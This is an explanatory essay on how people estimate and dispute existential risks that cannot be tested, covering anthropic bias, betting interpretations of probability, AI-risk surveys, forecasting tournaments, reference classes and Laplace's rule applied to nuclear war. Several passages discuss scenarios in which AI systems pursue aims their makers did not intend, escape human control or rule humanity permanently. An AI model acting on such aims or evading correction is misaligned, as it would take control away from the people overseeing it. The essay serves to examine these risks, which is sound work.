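# How to argue about existential risks that cannot be tested, and why the argument often ends in dismissal

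## Why some existential risks cannot be tested

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Scientists can estimate a few of these risks from physical records, as they do with asteroids. But most of these catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and if one did happen, there might be nobody left to learn from it. People still have to decide how seriously to take such risks, and they disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, cites a large survey in which AI researchers' estimates of the risk from AI ranged from 0% to 100%.

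The philosopher Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks* for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second category includes disasters that people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists several, such as a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level and permanently ends advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves also points out that extinction counts only if it comes early, since the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, and nobody calls that a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions.

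A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one. In the forecasting studies that supply most of the numbers in this debate, it means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That would be worse than any war on record, but nearly nine tenths of humanity could still be alive afterwards and able to study what went wrong.

### The obstacles to a test

Societies usually improve safety by learning from accidents and disasters, as they did from Chernobyl, Bhopal and a long series of epidemics. Bostrom argues that this kind of learning breaks down when the first failure is also the last. Most of the serious existential risks have no precedent, although other species die out all the time (about 99% of those that ever lived are gone) and some dangers, such as meteors, come in smaller versions. Experts' answers reflect this lack of precedent. *Prioritization of Risks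 from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about AI risks and found more disagreement over dangers without a historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, than over dangers with one, such as cybercrime.

We also cannot repeat the trial. A casino can check a die by rolling it ten thousand times, but history runs only once. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The Soviet Union dissolved without such a war, but this hardly refutes his estimate, which gave peace at least an even chance. Someone who had put the chance of war at one in a thousand would have considered peace at most about twice as likely as Kennedy did. If we look only at how the Cold War ended, it therefore favors the lower estimate by a factor of about two at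 most. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly called it absolutely certain that a nuclear war would come and that everyone would die in it. As Bostrom quotes the remark, it gives no date for the war, so strictly speaking even that forecast has not been refuted.

A stranger obstacle is that people can only observe a past that left someone alive to observe it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a toy example, adapted here to a thousand imaginary planets. Suppose each planet has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Five hundred planets have an eruption, and intelligent life survives on fifty of them. Adding the five hundred planets without an eruption gives 550 inhabited planets, of which only fifty, about 9%, had one. Inhabitants who took 9% as the risk would underestimate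 it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the event becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical rates deserve no confidence for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake. The intuition behind it is that our evidence is like the catch from a net with six-inch holes, which can't show how many small fish live in the pond. Thomas replies that surviving for a very long time is itself evidence, because it would be very unlikely if fatal events were common. Over twenty periods of the toy example, a species facing those odds has roughly one chance in 150,000 of surviving to the end. A long record of survival is therefore evidence of a low rate of fatal events. On Thomas's analysis, this lowers the estimate by as much as the missing planets raise it, so the observed frequency is a fair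 guide after all.

Thomas's argument seems stronger where the record is long and the danger was present throughout. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom wrote *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) after fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven might set off a process that would destroy the planet. They used the date at which the Earth formed as evidence that avoids the problem. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, which suggests such disasters are rare. None of this helps us judge the risk from a new technology. For example, humanity's long survival without machines cleverer than itself is no evidence about what happens once it has them.

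Evidence may also come too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. After extinction, nobody would be left to see the conclusive data. Survivors of other existential disasters may also lack such data. Greaves observes that someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be sure it was permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential.

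### Three ways to a probability

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* distinguishes three ways a forecaster might try to convince a skeptic of a probability that no experiment can supply, and finds all three inadequate for AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers. This requires many cases, and the process that produced them must resemble the one that will produce the next. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives an example where the cases are plentiful but too small. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and the death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that a terrorist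 attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. Titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern held across three orders of magnitude (each a factor of ten) and the estimate extends it across seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would lower the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, and the curve's slope had already shifted over the fifty years.

A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a model that everyone trusts. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes announces that the chance of catching a suspect on a particular night is exactly two thirds. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six plaster busts of Napoleon, one after another, for a jewel hidden in one of them, and only the jewel's location is uncertain. The method needs a model that leaves out nothing important. Physics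 sometimes provides one, but for AI the course of technical progress and the behaviour of governments and companies are unknown. Some forecasters have assumed that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, and have calculated from there. Even if the assumption holds, it leaves open whether people could control the machine.

The remaining method is judgement, in which a forecaster weighs whatever seems relevant and names a figure without deriving it. The reason to trust the figure is then normally the forecaster's record on earlier questions. Such a record is good evidence in politics, where similar questions recur. But suppose someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without giving reasons, that aliens would land within the year. Few people would start preparing, because they would have no reason to think that skill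 at predicting elections carries over to predicting alien landings. The essay makes the same complaint about forecasts of extinction by AI.

### What a subjective probability claims

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something, and it doesn't come from counted cases or a tested model. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction this century at 3% is about as confident of extinction as of drawing one of three marked balls from a bag of a hundred. There are no files to check this number against, as there are for a measured frequency, such as an insurer's report that 3% of a city's drivers had an accident last year.

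Philosophers have tried to make this precise through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the classic version to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In it, a ticket pays £100 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. If a person would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at £10, their probability for the event is 10%.

Betting also limits which probabilities a person can consistently hold together. Suppose someone gives each of two rival candidates a 30% chance of winning an election, but gives only a 50% chance that one of the two wins. That person will pay £30 for a ticket on each candidate, £60 in all, and sell for £50 a ticket on either of them winning, where each winning ticket pays £100. Whoever wins, the payouts cancel and the person loses £10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and it is the standard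 argument that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. But two people can both obey those rules even if one puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the other puts it at one in two.

The betting test fails for extinction. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on it, because a winner could never collect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one man in Britain did bet that the world would end at the solar eclipse of August 1999, and he stood to win a million pounds. But even a person who thinks extinction quite likely should refuse to pay anything for such a bet, so the price no longer reflects the belief. The two sides could reverse the payments, so that the person who doubts extinction pays now and gets the money back with a premium if the world still exists on an agreed date. But then the price also depends on interest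 rates, on trust, and on how much someone who expects the end wants cash in hand. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* conclude only that the betting interpretation is incomplete for events nobody can verify. One repair is to define the probability as the price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet, but this preserves the number's meaning without providing a way to check it.

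Bostrom defends the use of such numbers with the example of the first atomic bomb. Before the test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so objectively there was no danger. But the people deciding whether to go ahead did not know this, and Bostrom argues that the risk was real for them, because a decision can only rest on the best estimate available at the time.

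A person's p(doom) is their subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it, and that "doom" generally includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, the economics writer Tim Harford described the term as suddenly mainstream after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

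### The concerned and the sceptics

People divide loosely into two camps over numbers like these. The concerned accept substantial estimates of a speculative risk, while the sceptics reject them or put the risk very low. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast. On existential risk they counted 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The episodes run from 2018 to March 2026, so some of the arguments are older than the systems people now argue about, but the main lines of argument are still recognisable.

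People concerned about advanced AI reason roughly that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person, and nobody has shown how to make sure that such a system's goals leave room for people. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and no one has ever kept complex software free of bugs. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but humanity could not recover from extinction and try again. They also argue that the absence of past disasters is not reassuring, because the dangerous systems did not exist then, and that a frequency could be measured only after the disaster had happened, which would be too late to act. On this view the estimate does not have to be precise, because even a few per cent chance of extinction would be far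 more than the risk people tolerate from a bridge or an aircraft.

The sceptics answer that anyone can describe a disaster that has never happened, and that governments cannot prepare for all of them and are right to spend little on alien invasion. A frightening story needs evidence for each of its steps. Engineers design machines, and can design them without the drive to survive or dominate that evolution can produce. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects capable systems to arrive gradually, with time to find and fix faults along the way. LeCun argues that earlier breakthroughs provoked countermeasures, and that new AI techniques spread through the industry too fast for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. People who want to manipulate others with AI will face their targets' own AI assistants. If failures come small and early, and people can recover from them, then the chance of an existential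 catastrophe is very low, and heavy restrictions would give up real benefits to prevent an improbable event.

Koçak and colleagues point out that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. The two disagree about how fast AI capability will arrive and whether people could recover from the failures.

Some sceptics accept the exercise of estimating the risk and arrive at a small number, such as one in a thousand or one in a million. Others think nobody should give a number, large or small. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this on political grounds. A government that restricts people, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a guess is not such an explanation, even when it is stated as a precise number. Titotal makes the more practical objection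 that the estimates are so uncertain they are more likely to confuse than to inform.

A decent reply, which titotal sets out before rejecting it, is that people who decline to give a number still have to decide, and a rough figure at least exposes the decision to criticism. Someone who has no idea of the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and saying so adds information. Titotal answers that common sense limits a guess about Tanzania to a range of about five orders of magnitude, but nothing comparable limits a guess about extinction. That is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, but a weaker reason for giving none, because a government that does nothing about a risk is also acting on an unstated estimate of it.

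Since no test can decide between the camps, they have to argue, and the order in which they do it matters. They first need to state the claim so that both are disputing the same event. They can then compare it with past cases and deduce what they can from the steps that would have to occur before the disaster. They need to correct any resulting estimate for the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Next, they can consult other people's judgement and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the claim. Eventually somebody has to act, usually while the two sides still disagree.

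## Stating the claim so that both sides dispute the same thing

"This could end humanity" is too vague to argue about. One listener may take it as a prediction that everybody will be dead by 2100, and another as a warning that people might someday lose control of their machines. They can then disagree without contradicting each other. For both to dispute the same claim, the speaker has to name an outcome, a cause and a deadline, and state any assumption about what happens first.

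People easily forget to say what period an estimate of risk covers. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, an online study of 395 people in the United States, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500. Someone who quotes the 1% sounds far less alarmed than someone who quotes the 20%, but one person could hold both views. Even a constant risk accumulates over time, so 5% per century comes to about 23% over five centuries.

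The cause can be just as unclear. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus and the virus kills everyone, did AI cause the extinction? Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and worded the question in more than one way. Some respondents estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or something comparable, which seems to include the terrorist scenario. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, which seems to exclude it.

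A sceptic and a concerned person may also quote different probabilities from the same forecasters because the figures rest on different assumptions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. When the organisers later asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would exist by 2070, the median rose to 1%.

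A complete version of the claim might be that, if someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2070, AI systems that nobody can control will reduce the human population below 5,000 by the end of 2100. People who argue about this version will at least be arguing about the same event.

### Four claims in one sentence

"AI will kill us all" runs together several things that a person could accept or reject separately:

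1. Someone will build AI systems capable of overpowering humanity.
2. At least one of these systems will pursue aims that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human survival or freedom.
3. People will fail to notice and correct this in time.
4. The result will be the death of everyone, and not a smaller disaster or a permanent loss of control that people live through.

Anyone who rejects one of these claims has to reject the whole sentence, but the reasons for rejecting each claim have little in common. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some AI researchers doubt whether anyone will build a machine that beats people at every task. Those researchers doubt the first claim. Yann LeCun is confident that engineers will fix faults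 along the way, which is mainly a reason to doubt the third.

Some forecasters in the tournament doubted the fourth claim. They argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Someone who agrees could accept the first three claims, be very frightened of AI, and still think extinction very unlikely. Someone could also reject the second claim and still expect a disaster, because a dictator or a terrorist group might use an AI system that obeys them.

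The split also shows which evidence is relevant to each claim. Rapid progress on tests of AI ability supports the first claim, but has almost no bearing on whether survivors would hold out on a remote island.

### What counts as the end

The tournament's organisers counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. With eight billion people alive, that requires more than 99.9999% of them to die. A disaster that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 survivors and would not count. One reader of the results suspected that many forecasters had been picturing a disaster like this instead, which is presumably more likely.

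The organisers had to define "human" for their questions about how long humanity would last. According to Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute, a being counted as human if it descended from the people of 2022 through an unbroken chain of live births, could have viable children with those people, or looked like a member of the genus *Homo* to at least half of a panel of biology professors. Under this definition, humanity would presumably count as extinct if people gradually replaced themselves with digital minds, even if everyone involved had wanted it.

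In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study widened the outcome to include a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Grace and colleagues widened it further, asking about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The word "similarly" means each respondent must decide which kinds of disempowerment are as bad as extinction.

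Here is how the definitions sort three imaginary disasters, if the deaths in the first two all happen within five years:

| Definition | Half of humanity dies and the rest rebuild | Half a million people survive and never rebuild | Everyone lives, permanently under AI rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global catastrophe (2022 tournament) | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Extinction (2022 tournament) | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
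| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse (2023 follow-up) | Does not count | Counts | Probably does not count |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment (Grace and colleagues) | Does not count | Probably counts | Probably counts |

The choice of definition makes a large difference to the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the superforecasters' median probability is 9% for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 1% for extinction. The experts' medians are 20% and 6%. Someone who compared the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe with the experts' 6% for extinction would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters were more worried.

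It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing studies. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a scholarly chapter on estimates of existential hazards, notes that some studies estimate the chance of extinction and others the chance of something less severe. The tournament's experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while the AI researchers gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, so the two groups may not disagree.

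### How wording moves the number

Even when the outcome and deadline are fixed, the format of the question can greatly change people's answers. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than in the first survey. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

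The likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to move towards numbers they have just seen. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% on a percentage scale, because few people think to write 0.00001%. After reading the examples about lightning and newborn presidents, the same person looks for a number in the millions. Since the organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also gives no reason to prefer the lower number, since the examples could make answers too low just as a percentage scale could make them too high. I think most of these graduates probably had no particular probability in mind before they were asked.

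Grace and colleagues discuss this experiment and suggest that their respondents' training might make the effect weaker, though they do not rule it out. The researchers who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher numbers. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, adds that it assigned three versions of the extinction question at random and that the median was 5% or 10% for each. That is decent evidence that small changes of wording have little effect on this group's answers, but all three versions asked for a probability and none included a list of rare events for comparison.

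On other questions, the same researchers' answers depended heavily on wording. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The answers also varied with the question's format. Researchers who named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of mastering every task pointed to a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

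Small changes also make it risky to compare one poll with another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an audience's answers to an adapted version of the extinction question at Harvard University. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. But the adapted question added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of a blank. It was also asked more than two years later, to people who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

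### A vote share reported as a probability

Professional forecasters can also lose track of the question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a regular survey of 339 experts, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario and a 28% chance that it would best match a "slow" one.

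The experts were asked what percentage of the panel's own members would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to take 55% of the vote, for example, may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 75% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. The share of the panel this expert expects to choose "rapid" is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 23%. A second expert thinks the chance is 50%, but expects the panel to be more reluctant to choose "rapid", with 40% choosing it if rapid progress happens and 6% if it does not. The expected share is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 6%, which is also 23%. Both experts give the same number, although the second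 considers rapid progress two and a half times as likely as the first does.

Even this assumes that everyone did the calculation. Few people would in the middle of a long survey, and at least one respondent later admitted that they had simply given a probability. So the published average probably mixes answers to different questions.

The institute asked the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. That would make a direct forecast impossible to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report within about a month to describe the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It also said the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which is fair, since this was one of 18 questions. But no correction can establish what each respondent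 had in mind. A critic suggested asking experts next time for both their own probability of rapid progress and a forecast of the panel's votes.

### Whether the claim needs a mechanism

Some AI researchers had a more basic complaint about the survey by Grace and colleagues. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and left unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would arrive. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some of them required respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to outperform people at every task. This objection applies to a question about the long-run effects of such machines, but not to the three extinction questions, whose wording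 doesn't include that assumption.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. A survey can ask this without specifying how the catastrophe would happen, just as a life insurer can estimate an eighty-year-old's chance of dying within a year without predicting the cause. A researcher who fears several disasters would also understate the total risk by counting only one.

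But the insurer has records of many deaths, while someone estimating the chance of extinction has little to reason from except the ways it might happen. If one researcher pictures an engineered virus and another a machine takeover, the median estimate describes neither scenario. Grace's reply gives good reason to ask researchers what they believe, but less reason to treat their answers as a measurement of the risk.

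Naming a mechanism can also distort people's estimates. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, and 10% for the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the same gap had appeared in the 2022 survey. Perhaps describing how the disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

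### Signs that two people are answering different questions

Two people can check whether they are disputing the same claim by changing one part of it and seeing whether the gap between their estimates closes. If a sceptic goes from 0.1% to 10% once permanent loss of control counts as well as death, the two disagreed mostly about which outcomes to count. Changing the deadline can also narrow the gap. The two camps in the 2023 follow-up came much closer together when asked about bad outcomes over a thousand years.

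Another sign is a reply that addresses a different claim. If one person says that nobody knows how to control a machine smarter than its makers, and another answers that no such machine will be built, the second person has not yet disputed the first person's claim.

Sometimes one person's answers contradict each other. The median college graduate in the tournament's public survey expected humanity to die out in the year 2500, but expected only nine billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, nine billion births would take roughly 70 years. Williams calls the birth figure overly pessimistic, and many respondents probably guessed each number without checking it against the other.

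Two people can also interpret the same words differently. In the 2025 panel's "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a full day, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, while some respondents thought the scenario had already come true. Before comparing percentages, it helps to describe a few borderline cases, such as half a million survivors who never rebuild, or a comfortable population permanently under AI rule, and ask each person whether each case counts.

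## Choosing a reference class

Once both sides are disputing the same event, they can ask how often similar events have happened. Psychologists call this taking the outside view, and most of the evidence for it comes from everyday projects.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the book would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as the others, but he now recalled that about 40% of such teams had never finished, and he could not think of one that had taken less than seven years. The book took eight more years to finish.

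The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from the details of the case, such as how many chapters remained and how quickly they had written the first two. The outside view starts from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Fox's reference class was earlier curriculum teams, and its base rate of failure was 40%. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman admits that Fox's figures were accurate by luck, and recommends using the base rate only as a starting point and adjusting it for what is special about the case.

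How far to adjust depends on how well such details have predicted outcomes before. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, give the example of an editor who is more impressed by a manuscript than by 95% of similar books. The editor should expect the book to outsell 95% of similar books if editors' impressions predict sales perfectly, and to have average sales if they don't predict sales at all. Real cases fall somewhere in between. Nobody knows how well anyone's impressions predict extinction, so two people who agreed on a base rate could still disagree about how far to move from it.

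The outside view is a reason to distrust both plans to keep advanced AI under control and companies' timetables for building it. It may seem to favor the sceptics, since the concerned often reason from detailed scenarios of a kind nobody has seen, but the error that psychologists found in the inside view was mostly too much optimism about plans. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or spells of bad weather. If ten independent problems like these each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is only 35%.

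### One case, many classes

A publisher who wants to predict a book's sales could compare it with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky describe this choice as a trade-off. The broadest class has the most data, but many books in it have little in common with the new one. The author's other books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only three of them, and the new one could sell better or worse than all three.

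Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Alan Hájek states it, any case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and nothing in the data shows which class is correct. Always taking the narrowest class doesn't help, because that class contains only the case itself. *Multitudinous outside views* makes the related point that people need some idea of which cases are similar before they can look up a base rate. So the outside view depends on the kind of judgement it was meant to replace.

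The choice of reference class hardly matters in many practical settings. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, suggests that a driver's estimated accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on the past data used, which is good enough for an insurer. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when making predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for any single individual. The problem therefore remains for human extinction, which is a single case.

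### Asteroids and natural extinction

The method works well for asteroids. Thousands of small ones have hit the Earth, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, so astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit, even though nobody has observed such an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor add that researchers can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. An asteroid at least five kilometres across hits about once every six million years, or about a 1 in 60,000 chance per century, according to estimates collected in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019).

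This extrapolation deserves more trust than the one from past terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, because the same physics governs small and large impacts. But it covers only the chance that an asteroid arrives. Titotal notes that there is no reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wanted an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. They used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, it would have about a one in ten chance. They conclude that the true yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and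 probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 per year.

These are the chances of surviving so long if the risk were that high. The chance that the risk is that high also depends on what someone believed before looking at the fossils. The distinction hardly matters when the odds are one in a million, but it could when they are one in ten.

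One worry about this calculation is that only survivors can do it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address this by assuming that a new species must pass a further step, such as inventing writing or science, before anyone can study its past. They then ask how long the species that pass this step would find they had already survived.

A species that faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, and had a one in a million chance each year of making the breakthrough to science, would nearly always die out first. The few that succeeded would take only about a thousand years on average, since the slower ones would already be extinct. Their scientists would find a short record, so a record of 200,000 years is still evidence of a low risk. In this model, survivor bias raises the stricter limit by only about a fifth and the looser one by less than a factor of two, however slow the breakthrough is.

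The argument fails if every species takes the same time to develop science. If that time were exactly 200,000 years, any species with scientists would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. A species with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction would have about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years, and anyone who considers such lucky survivors should also consider species that happen to develop science early. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but spread widely in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is evidence that cultural development has no fixed timetable, but it is less direct evidence about how long a species takes to develop science.

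Other data fit these limits. The highest mammal estimate they cite is about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Human-like species typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. These comparisons suffer less from survivor bias, because our ability to study fossils doesn't depend on how long most other mammals survived.

None of this limits the risks that people have created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest limit for all natural causes.

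A base rate can still show how much explanation a claim about a modern danger needs. Suppose someone says that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. Our ancestors also faced natural diseases, so the claim implies that modern conditions have made these diseases at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps more than 870 times. Air travel might account for some of that increase, but the person making the claim needs to explain how.

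### A nuclear example

Estimating the chance of nuclear war is harder because the record is short and contains no nuclear exchange. A common approach is to use a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of occurring every year, and that every value of that chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. After N years without the event, the estimated chance of it occurring in the next year is 1/(N + 2).

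The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, which gave the world two nuclear powers. No nuclear exchange occurred in the 77 years from 1949 to 2025, so the rule gives a 1/79 chance, or about 1.3%, of one in the next year.

Over the 74 years to the end of the century, the estimated risk depends on whether the forecaster keeps updating it. Under Laplace's rule, each peaceful year lowers the estimate for the next, from 1/79 to 1/80 and so on. The chance of peace throughout is therefore 78/79 × 79/80 × … × 151/152, which simplifies to 78/152, or 51%, so the chance of at least one exchange is 49%. A forecaster who instead keeps the risk at 1/79 every year gets a 61% chance of at least one exchange.

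*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* argues that forecasters should not hold the yearly risk of war fixed when they are unsure of it. A fixed rate treats the risk as known, like the odds of a fair coin, so even a thousand years of peace would not change the estimate. In the paper's example, a fixed rate gives a 76% chance of war over 100 years, while a model that updates the rate gives 57%. Updating makes more sense when the rate is a guess, but Laplace's rule, which updates in this way, still assumes that the underlying danger stays the same. If many more countries acquire nuclear weapons, peace in the 1970s is weaker evidence about the 2070s.

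We can also change the class:

| Reference class | Chance in the next year | Chance over the next 74 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years with at least two nuclear powers, 1949 to 2025 | 1.3% | 49% |
| The same years, with a lower starting estimate | 0.8% | 37% |
| Years since the Cold War ended, 1992 to 2025 | 2.8% | 68% |
| Years since the first nuclear attack, 1945 to 2025 | 2.4% | 73% |

The second row corrects an obvious fault in Laplace's rule. With no data, the rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of a war in the first twelve months to 92%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests taking a better starting estimate from another reference class, such as how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war. Its illustrative figure of about 1 in 50 changes the formula to 1/(N + 52), which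 now gives 1/129.

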